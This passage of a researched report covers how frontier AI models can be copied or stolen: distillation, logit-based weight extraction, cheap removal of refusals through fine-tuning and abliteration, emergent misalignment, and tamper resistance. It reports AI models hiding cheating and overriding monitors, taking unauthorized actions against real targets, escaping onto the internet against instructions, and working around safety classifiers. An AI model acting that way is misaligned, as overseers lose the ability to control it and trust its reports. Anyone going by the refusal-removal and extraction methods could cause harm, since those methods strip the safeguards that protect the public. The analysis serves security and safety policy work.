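The US agencies go further and call distillation the core of these companies' AI development, but the volumes don't really support that. If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 150 billion tokens. Moonshot AI used 15.5 trillion tokens to pretrain Kimi K2, about 100 times as many. A model still needs most of its own pretraining before it can learn much from another model's outputs. But distillation data is more valuable per token because it shows a capable model solving hard problems, and Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

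Distilled models may also fall short of their teachers. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made this point in an April memo, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) summarises his view that such models only appear to match American ones, at a fraction of the cost.

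The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weaker at hacking than its other scores would imply. That is plausible, because American services block many hacking requests, which leaves few examples to copy. But distillation also transfers general reasoning, and Anthropic found that it can help a student model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges barely mention those subjects.

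### What defences have achieved

Defences have made distillation harder without stopping it. Anthropic's clearest success was against Zhipu, which tried to copy Fable's hacking skills. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up because of Fable's stronger safeguards and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, so it still had capable models to copy.

Banning accounts has a similar limit. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Counting requests doesn't always help to spot such accounts either. At its peak, Alibaba allegedly sent nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 each, which a busy programming agent might also send. Moonshot AI allegedly sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account, similar to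 a light user. Anthropic therefore also looks for signs that many accounts belong to the same organisation, and asks some users to prove their identity.

Hiding the model's reasoning has helped only partly. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to get it to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company then used the successful techniques on a larger scale. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek allegedly found a way to recover Claude's full reasoning from a reference code it returned instead. The security company Xint reported a related flaw that let researchers move reasoning between OpenAI's models, according to *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026).

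Anthropic has since made it harder for new accounts to edit the earlier part of a conversation, a common way of tricking Claude into revealing its reasoning. It has not published results showing how well the change works.

The US agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers so that they make worse training data. This could waste a rival's money without alerting it, but a developer that mistook an honest customer for a distiller would secretly give that customer worse answers. No defence changes the fact that an answer good enough for a paying customer is usually good enough to train on.

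### Can someone recover weights through a public service?

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers recovered a small part of a closed model's weights using only its public service. They targeted the model's last step, which turns its internal summary of the text into a score for every possible next token. This step is z = Wx, where x is the summary (a list of d numbers), W is a matrix of weights, and z is the list of scores.

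A model may have 100,000 possible tokens but only a few thousand numbers in x. If d is the length of x, every list of scores is a mixture of the same d columns of W. The researchers could find d by collecting more than d lists and counting how many were linearly independent. They could then calculate W, apart from an unknown d-by-d matrix that mixes its columns. Services didn't show users the full list of scores, but at the time they offered enough control over the output for the researchers to work it out.

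The researchers recovered this layer from two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also found d for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was then widely used, and estimated that recovering its whole layer would cost under $2,000. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated d for the same model at about 4,096. OpenAI and Google restricted the features that had made Carlini and colleagues' attack possible.

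This layer is a tiny part of a large model. In Kimi K2, which has about 160,000 possible tokens and a d of 7,168, it would hold about 1.1 billion of more than a trillion weights, or 0.1%. The layer can't answer questions without the rest of the model. The method also depends on the last step being a simple multiplication, and the model as a whole is more complex than that. Nobody has publicly shown how to recover a complete leading model this way.

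### What a leak would add

Theft is the only one of these routes that delivers the whole closed model.

| Route | Abilities | Closed model's weights | Closed model's trained goals | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Similar to closed models from months earlier | None | None directly | No training needed, but users wait for the release |
| Distillation | Some of them, best where the data is good | None | Possibly some traits | Perhaps several months of development |
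| Extraction through a service | Almost none | One layer in published attacks | None | Almost none |
| Theft | All of the model's own abilities | All | All, until someone changes them | The whole lag |

Distillation may pass some of the teacher's traits to the student through the training data, but the student's developer decides what else to teach it. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards against misuse do not carry over to models distilled from it.

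If open-weight developers match a closed model L months after its release, and its weights leak after t months, the leak makes those abilities available L − t months early. For example, if the lag is eight months and the leak happens after three, whoever obtains the weights gains five months. A criminal group that waited would eventually get something similar for free, but companies would have had longer to fix the flaws the group might exploit.

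A short lag before others build equally capable models also limits how much perfect security can achieve. If the lag is six months, a leak at a random point within it would come three months early on average. If the chance of such a leak is 10%, preventing it would delay the spread of the model's abilities by an average of only 0.3 months, or about nine days. With a lag of three years and the same 10% chance, the average delay would be almost two months. These averages are less reassuring if a few months without working controls could cause a disaster.

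A leak could matter more than this calculation suggests. The lag could be much longer for a model that makes an unusually large jump, as Mythos Preview did in hacking. It would also grow if Chinese companies stopped releasing the weights of their best models, as Alibaba already has with some of its own. And a rival developer with stolen weights could distil the model on its own machines, using the full reasoning and every token's probability, without risking an account ban.

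## What is different about a copy taken before release?

A thief who takes a model before its release gains a longer lead over everyone who has to wait for a similar one. If open-weight developers match a model eight months after its release, someone who stole it three months before release is 11 months ahead of them. Depending on when the thief took it, the copy may also have fewer built-in safeguards than the public version, and the developer may not have finished testing it.

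### Four stages compared

The table compares four copies a thief might find on a developer's machines. A "helpful-only" version is one the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing.

| Copy | Built-in safeguards | External safeguards left behind | Testing so far | Do outsiders know it exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from before post-training | Almost none | Internal access limits | Mostly measures of training progress | Rarely |
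| Helpful-only version | Few or no refusals | Internal access limits and monitoring | Some, mainly of dangerous abilities | They know that developers make such versions, but seldom the details |
| Finished model awaiting release | The full set | Internal monitoring, and any filters ready for launch | Partly complete | Only if the developer announces it or word gets out |
| Released model | The full set | Filters, account checks and monitoring of users | The developer's full tests, often some outside tests, and experience from public use | Yes |

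How a base checkpoint eventually behaves depends mostly on what its new holder trains it to do.

A checkpoint from partway through post-training can have faults that the finished model lacks. While training the model behind Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic used examples in which a model behaves badly and then reports it. Anthropic wanted the model to learn only the reporting, but because of a bug it also learned the bad behaviour. According to the Risk Report passages that Mowshowitz quotes, this version was about twice as likely as a comparable Mythos Preview checkpoint to continue a harmful answer that someone else had started. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, and Anthropic still restarted training from before the error, but neither step could have corrected a copy that someone had already taken.

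Developers make helpful-only versions because when a model refuses a dangerous question, testers can't tell whether it knows the answer. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists other internal versions that could be more dangerous than the public one. Some are "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour. Others get extra training in dangerous subjects to show how capable a malicious user could make the model.

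Anthropic made one such model from an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8, training it to score as high as it could by any means. When researchers told it they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating or override its monitor. A thief who took this copy by mistake might find it less useful than the ordinary model. A helpful-only copy would save the thief some work, but probably not much, since removing refusals from a finished model usually takes little further training.

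### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same file

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners who defend important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with the same weights.

Fable 5 runs behind additional classifiers, which are separate programs that check for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to distil the model, and work on building frontier AI. If the cybersecurity classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 at hacking, while Mythos 5, for which Anthropic lifts the relevant safeguards, does far better.

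Copies of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be the same file, without the classifiers, so someone who stole Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups trying to make chemical or biological weapons. A theft can therefore give someone abilities that the public doesn't have, even after the model's release.

The copy would still include the model's post-training, but that training may not be enough to control it. In July, AISI tested several models on a hacking challenge, with internet access and their cybersecurity filters off. ai.rud.is reports that in 10 of 122 runs, models acted against real targets without permission. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to approve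 the change. Because AISI had set the models a hacking task, the results are weak evidence of how often they would do this in ordinary use.

### When filters were off inside Anthropic

External safeguards can be missing even while a developer still controls the weights. For eleven months, Anthropic's biological filters were off for its human feedback contractors because of a setting that the company had meant only for internal use.

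These contractors rated and tested Claude's answers, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the model, not just rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, but according to The Next Web, many vendors had no screening that could stop even someone seeking help with a known type of weapon. Anthropic concluded that a dangerous person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

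Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers sought dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations contained information that could have both harmless and harmful uses. The review could have missed something, since staff relied on Sonnet 5 to choose most of what they read.

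The contractors who accessed Mythos Preview without permission that spring also used it without the biological filters. In both cases, Anthropic could at least review transcripts afterwards, which it could not do for a stolen copy.

Developers also switch filters off on purpose. Anthropic did this for the cybersecurity tests in which its models broke into real computer systems. Testers need to know what a model can do without filters, so some people and machines will always have access to a less protected version.

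### How long models stay in internal use

Developers seldom announce when their staff start using a new model, so public records mostly show only the minimum time it was in use before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was taking part in cybersecurity tests in January 2026, the month before the finished model was released. It gained unauthorised access to an outside system during one of those tests, but Anthropic identified the incident only in August, about six months after the release.

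Anthropic's staff were also using Mythos Preview heavily in April 2026, according to the company's risk assessment of the model, while Anthropic kept it from general release. Outsiders had learned of the model before Anthropic intended, because a misconfigured website system exposed information about it in March.

By July 15, Anthropic staff were using "Model 2" heavily for programming, agent work and producing training data, but the public learned about it only on August 14. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and tests many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release, so Model 2 may not have been the only one of its kind.

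SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a smaller advance than Mythos Preview brought. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. The difference was larger on a test of finding the causes of past technical problems at Anthropic, with Model 2 scoring 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. A rival developer might value that skill more than a higher general score.

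Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before its staff began using it widely, and first tried it in settings with stronger controls. But the review was much shorter than the review before a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among key staff. Much of the evidence for such a review comes from older checkpoints. In August, Model 2 still hadn't gone through the full set of pre-release tests, and its weights had no more than Anthropic's usual ASL-3 protection.

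In May, an unreleased OpenAI model built to work on a task for a long time attracted attention for its ability in mathematics. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the model had ignored an instruction to keep some test results private, broken out onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and returned it to internal use. When the company disclosed the incident, at least ten weeks after it happened, the model was still unreleased. A copy taken before the withdrawal would not have included any changes OpenAI then made to the weights.

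Internal use can reveal problems before release. Anthropic says that through monitoring it found rare cases of a later model, Mythos 5.1, working around safety classifiers. But a model in internal use can already do valuable work, which makes it worth stealing.

State laws don't require developers to tell the public about unreleased models. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use, usually every three months, but the reports go privately to a state office. An earlier version of the bill would have made them public, and companies opposed it. New York's RAISE Act uses nearly identical language about internal use. From 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether those plans are adequate.

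The gap between internal and public models may be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people who worried that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were gaining capabilities faster than people were learning to control them. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) adds that both companies were discussing whether to keep their strongest models for internal use or allow only certain outside uses, but had not announced a decision. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

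### Should security be in place before training ends?

The main argument for early security is that a model can be stolen before its release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that developers should protect their riskiest internal models more strongly than their public ones, starting with security that could stop attackers in RAND's class 4.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model spends three months in internal use and then six months as a public product, with the same chance of theft each day. Security that cuts this chance by 90% would reduce the expected number of thefts over the nine months by 90% if the developer introduced it at the start, but by only 60% if the developer waited until release. The early thefts could also do more harm. Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software, and the project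 found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. A thief who already had a copy could have looked for the same flaws before they were fixed.

Both companies have started to act earlier. Anthropic said in November that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after an internal research model broke through its network restrictions. It now requires frontier training to run without an internet connection and assesses risks at several stages of development. These rules should make it harder for a model to get onto the internet and for an intruder to send weights out.

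*Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that OpenAI's rule requiring safeguards during development for the most dangerous models could still miss some internal models. A helpful-only version or a research model might never undergo the tests that would put it at the highest danger level, and another internal model might be more dangerous than the public one but fall just short of that level.

There is a reasonable case for protecting early checkpoints less strictly. A model partway through pretraining has learned less than the finished one. Developers also usually take smaller training steps towards the end of pretraining, which tends to improve the model noticeably. Even after pretraining, a base model lacks the skill at hard problems that reinforcement learning on maths and programming adds.

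Early checkpoints can be harder to copy and run. A 16-bit checkpoint takes four times as long to transfer as a four-bit version that the developer has prepared for use, and it needs more hardware to run. A checkpoint saved for resuming training also includes the training algorithm's records, which add roughly 12 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. A thief can leave those records behind and compress the weights, but may still need to write software for an architecture that nobody outside the company has used.

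These difficulties would probably stop a hobbyist, but not a rival developer. A company that trains its own leading models already has the staff, data and software for post-training. With a stolen base checkpoint, it could skip expensive pretraining and would have few built-in refusals to remove. A state could recruit or compel such a company to help. The case for lighter protection doesn't extend to helpful-only versions or finished models, which are at least as useful to a thief as the public version.

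A developer could therefore tighten its security as a model improves, as long as the strongest protection is in place before staff start using the model for real work. Weak security early on is still a risk, even if early checkpoints have little value, because an intruder who gets into the training systems then may be able to stay hidden and take the finished model months later.

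## What can the holder of a copy change in the model?

Someone with a copy of a model can usually stop it refusing dangerous requests, often for a few hundred dollars or less. Adding dangerous abilities is much more expensive, and when OpenAI tried it on one of its own models, the gains were moderate in biology and close to zero in hacking. Training can also change the goals a model appears to have, but most of the evidence concerns accidental changes. There is much less evidence that anyone can give a model a lasting goal of their choice.

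### Training a model to stop refusing

Refusals come mostly from post-training, so further training can reverse them, and researchers have known since 2023 that very little of it is needed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to AI, summarises the early results. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few adversarial examples weakened a model's safety training, and that even harmless examples could weaken it to some extent. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA, the light fine-tuning method described earlier, to undo the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing. Another team needed only about a hundred examples.

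Later work by Qi and colleagues suggests why this is so easy. According to the summary in *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. So a model that has already begun to comply tends to carry on.

Light fine-tuning takes little computing time even for very large models. Moonshot AI cites a speed of 45 tokens a second for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 on two gaming cards. At that speed, one pass through a hundred examples of 500 tokens each would take about 19 minutes. A model that large might need more examples, but computing time would still not be the obstacle.

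In 2025, OpenAI removed the refusals from its own model gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights. It did this by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The model's refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

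Researchers have also removed refusals from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, but the developer can still withdraw a version modified that way.

### Cutting refusal out of the weights

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a way to stop refusals without any further training. As a model reads a request, it represents the text internally as a long list of numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), they averaged these numbers over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The difference is a direction, r. If x is the model's internal state and r has length one, then

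x′ = x − (r·x)r

is the same state with that direction removed. When the researchers removed it throughout a model, the model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones. They found this in 13 chat models.

Someone with the weights can make the change permanent by building it into them, which is called abliteration. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), this takes a few hundred prompts and a single GPU, and anyone can download software that automates it. Hugging Face and LibreAGI host large numbers of these "abliterated" models.

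Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each. But pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect, a trade-off between refusing fewer harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. This may be why removing just one direction often works well.

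Refusing a request is also separate from recognising that it is harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in different languages, cites work by Zhao and colleagues that found a separate direction for each. A model can answer a request while still representing it as harmful, so removing refusals may leave intact what the model has learned about harm and remove only the usual effect of that knowledge on its answers.

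### Are newer models harder to edit?

A newer editing method, called ARA, adjusts parts of the network so that their outputs on harmful requests resemble their outputs on harmless ones, without looking for a refusal direction. ARA's developer claimed that older methods were failing on the latest models. Young tested this claim on pairs of older and newer open-weight models from the same developers.

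Young applied ARA and three direction-based methods to each model in the four main pairs. An automatic judge then counted how many of 972 harmful prompts each model still refused. The table shows the result of the edit that worked best on each model.

| Model | Released | Refused before editing | Refused after the best edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 76.8% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 89.9% | 14.0% |
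| Gemma-2-27B | June 2024 | 88.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | April 2026 | 89.3% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | March 2025 | 83.2% | 3.6% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | December 2025 | 84.1% | 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | September 2024 | 55.7% | 3.7% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | June 2025 | 73.6% | 4.0% |

For every model, at least one edit removed most of its refusals. The newer Qwen and OLMo models kept more of theirs than their predecessors did, but Google's newer Gemma model kept almost none.

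Individual methods sometimes failed. One method cut OLMo 2's refusals to 3.6% but left Olmo 3.1's at 65%, and another had no useful effect on Gemma 4. But an attacker can try several methods and keep the best result. Other people had published edited versions of some of these models, and several of those versions refused even fewer prompts than Young's. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%. Both had average scores on ordinary ability tests within a point of the original model's.

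The exact percentages are uncertain. Young made most of the edits only once, and repeat runs on two smaller models suggest that results typically vary by about 9 percentage points. Nobody has checked the automatic judge against human ratings of edited models. Neither problem is large enough to explain a fall from about 90% to about 1%.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily make it good at the tasks it used to refuse. Young cites an experiment in which removing a refusal direction raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, while the score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. The edit gives the holder access to abilities the model already has, so the danger depends on how capable the model was before the edit.

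### Narrow training can change broad conduct

Training can also change behavior that has no obvious connection to the examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They reported it in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

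The model still answered most questions normally. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original study found misaligned answers to 20% of prompts on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for producing interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the share was 6%. The 6% figure better indicates how broad the change was.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on secure code and another on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Neither became misaligned, so flawed code alone can't explain the effect. A plausible explanation is that the original examples showed an assistant secretly harming its user, and the model learned something about that kind of character as well as about code.

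OpenAI researchers found the same effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Training on incorrect answers in any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

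The researchers repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse, and it became misaligned to a similar degree, so emergent misalignment isn't just the loss of refusals. It also appeared with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers instead of giving it bad ones to copy. Wang and colleagues think this means training strengthens something the model had already learned.

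### How reliable is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the result in GPT-4o but had less success with open-weight models. They trained 12 of these on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code, using two random seeds per model. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became more misaligned with both seeds, and three others did so with one.

For example, the researchers asked both copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The copy trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

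The two models that were consistently affected both have more than 200 billion parameters, which suggests that large models are more susceptible. The leading closed models are probably at least that large, so the effect could matter more for a stolen model than for most of the models that researchers test.

Other studies have found very different rates of misaligned answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% for three models, each fine-tuned on medicine, finance or sports. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models in which the rate was well under 1%.

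Some of this variation comes from the training examples. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 sets of examples and measured eight kinds of bad conduct, such as deception and dangerous advice. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but other sets of examples had large effects.

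They measured the change as

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of bad conduct before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate after it. If the rate rises from 20% to 60%, Δ is 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for Mistral's Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts barely changed.

The result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect the method more than the model, since the fine-tuning reached the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers because the others use a different design. Ministral's high score could be partly due to lost competence, as the model lost almost seven points on ability tests. Gemma-4-31B changed little overall, with an average of 0.079, but its deception score was 0.425.

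Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size. This doesn't necessarily contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, because the largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters. But Ministral shows that a model doesn't have to be enormous to change a lot when the examples are different.

Someone who fine-tunes a copy for an ordinary purpose can often avoid misaligning it. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, before they became misaligned, so stopping early usually prevented the misalignment. A careless holder could still train for too long and misalign the model by accident.

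### How lasting is the change?

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then fully suppressed the resulting misalignment with about 200 harmless examples.

Rao and colleagues tested whether such a repair lasts. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to correct the model and protect it against the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the apparent protection depended on that difference in length. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round made the model misaligned again.

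A repair can also hide bad conduct without removing all of it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three common remedies all reduced misalignment, but some of it came back when a prompt contained particular cues, much like a backdoor. Someone who tested a repaired model only with ordinary questions could conclude too early that it was safe.

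### Adding dangerous abilities

Wallace and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss-120b. They acted as an attacker who had expert staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods, so few real attackers would have been better equipped.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, and also trained it on specialist questions and web research. Its scores rose substantially on many tests. On questions about creating biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above their estimate of expert performance. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though part of the training targeted that skill.

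The modified model was still mostly weaker than OpenAI's o3, a closed model from earlier that year. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lost on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It scored three to five points above DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser, so the original model already had much of the ability that seemed new.

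The hacking results support this interpretation. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not reveal any hidden ability. After training on 264 practice puzzles, the model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. On simulated networks, both the model and o3 failed every time unless they had hints. The model often ran out of time or gave up on a promising approach, which are weaknesses in long tasks generally rather than gaps in its knowledge of hacking.

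Repeated attempts would help some attackers. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles at least once if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws could fail that often without consequence, but so many failures would risk exposing an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach the company's "High" danger level in biology and chemistry or in hacking. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to publish the original model, but it also published many of the test results behind the conclusion.

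Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that a real attacker might do better. Their specialist training set was fairly small, their software tools were basic, and they did not try further pretraining. An attacker could try to add back the dangerous material that OpenAI had removed from the original pretraining data. Some evidence suggests this wouldn't help much. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology material in gpt-oss's pretraining data, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction.

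The experiment is better evidence of how much fine-tuning can add than of how dangerous a copy would be today. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning, which left less for an attacker to gain. The same probably applies to other finished models. But the strongest models, such as Kimi K3 and Mythos 5, are now much more capable to begin with, so someone with a copy would not need to add much capability.

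*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for judging the worst-case risk of an open-weight model by what it can do after malicious fine-tuning. The same reasoning applies to a closed model that someone might steal.

### What someone can learn by looking inside

A holder can also study how a copy works internally, while a closed model's customers normally see only its answers. One tool for this is the persona vector, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a researcher describes a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter users, in ordinary language. The method then compares the model's internal activity in answers that show the trait with its activity in answers that don't.

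The persona vector v is the average activity with the trait minus the average without it. If x is the model's internal state, changing it to

x + αv

strengthens the trait when α is positive and weakens it when α is negative. This works while the model is running and needs no retraining. A researcher can also measure how strongly a model's activity points along v, which gives some warning if fine-tuning has made the trait stronger.

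Wang and colleagues looked for traits without naming them in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, in this case 2.1 million of them. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning made it misaligned, selected 1,000 features that had become more active, and tested which ones affected its behavior. The feature with the strongest effect corresponded to what they called a "toxic persona". Increasing its activity made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

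The feature could also distinguish the misaligned models in the study from the normal ones, sometimes before ordinary testing revealed a problem. A holder could use such a method to check a modified copy for damage, and a developer could use it to check its own model.

These methods measure a model's activity while it processes text, and a researcher has to name a trait or supply an earlier version of the model for comparison. The researcher could easily miss a goal that nobody thought to look for, or one that affects behavior only in rare situations. Researchers can also learn little from a flattery vector about what a model would try to achieve over weeks of independent work.

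Some internal signals of misalignment are unreliable too. Earlier researchers noticed that a model's weights changed direction abruptly around the time it became misaligned. Rao and colleagues saw a similar shift in their first round of training but not in later rounds, even though the model's behavior kept changing. Nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights, or reliably edit one goal without affecting anything else.

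### Could someone install a goal of their choice?

A goal chosen by the holder would have to guide the model in situations unlike its training and survive at least some further training. The studies of emergent misalignment don't show that a holder can instill such a goal. The models in those studies became malicious in a general way, usually in a minority of answers, and the result could change with the random seed.

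The result of fine-tuning depends on what the model has already learned as well as on what the new holder wants. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

Anthropic came closer to installing a chosen goal when it trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to score as high as possible by any means. The result suggests that a skilled team can produce a strong tendency on purpose. It doesn't show whether the tendency would last through further training or guide the model on unscored tasks.

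A rival developer with a stolen copy could redo all of post-training with its own preferences. It would have roughly the same tools as the original developer and would find it just as hard to check the result. If anyone could install goals reliably, developers would already be using the method to make their own models safe. But a criminal might accept much lower reliability than a developer would, since a model that succeeds at fraud nine times out of ten is still useful to a criminal.

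Once a model has stopped refusing requests, many holders would only need to write their goal in the prompt, where they can change it whenever they like. The model may still make mistakes in pursuing the goal because its ability is limited. Training a goal into the model is more useful to someone who plans to give the copy to other people, because those people will write their own prompts.

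## Can safeguards be made to survive modification?

Developers can make some safeguards harder to remove, but nobody has made one that would stop someone with the weights and enough data and computing power. The most durable method so far is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Training a model to withstand tampering looked promising in 2024 but did poorly when other researchers tested it. Both methods target dangerous abilities or refusals, and there is much less evidence that developers can make a model's good goals survive modification.

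### How much resistance is enough?

Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes someone who has the weights to remove the built-in safeguards. Most studies measure it in fine-tuning steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training software updates the weights once. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, points out that the attacker's cost depends on both the number of steps and the price of each one. The attacker also has to find or write the training examples, which can cost more than the computing.

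Having a copy of a model gives an attacker no advantage if removing its safeguard takes more resources than the attacker's next best option, such as training a similar model or downloading an open-weight one. A thief inside a developer's network might also find a checkpoint from before the developer added the safeguard.

Suppose it would cost $300 million to train a similar model and no open-weight model is as good. A safeguard that costs $1 million to remove would stop a small criminal gang, but a government would pay. Once somebody publishes an equally capable model that is easy to modify, even a safeguard that costs $100 million to remove achieves nothing, because attackers can use the other model.

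### Why no safeguard can be absolute

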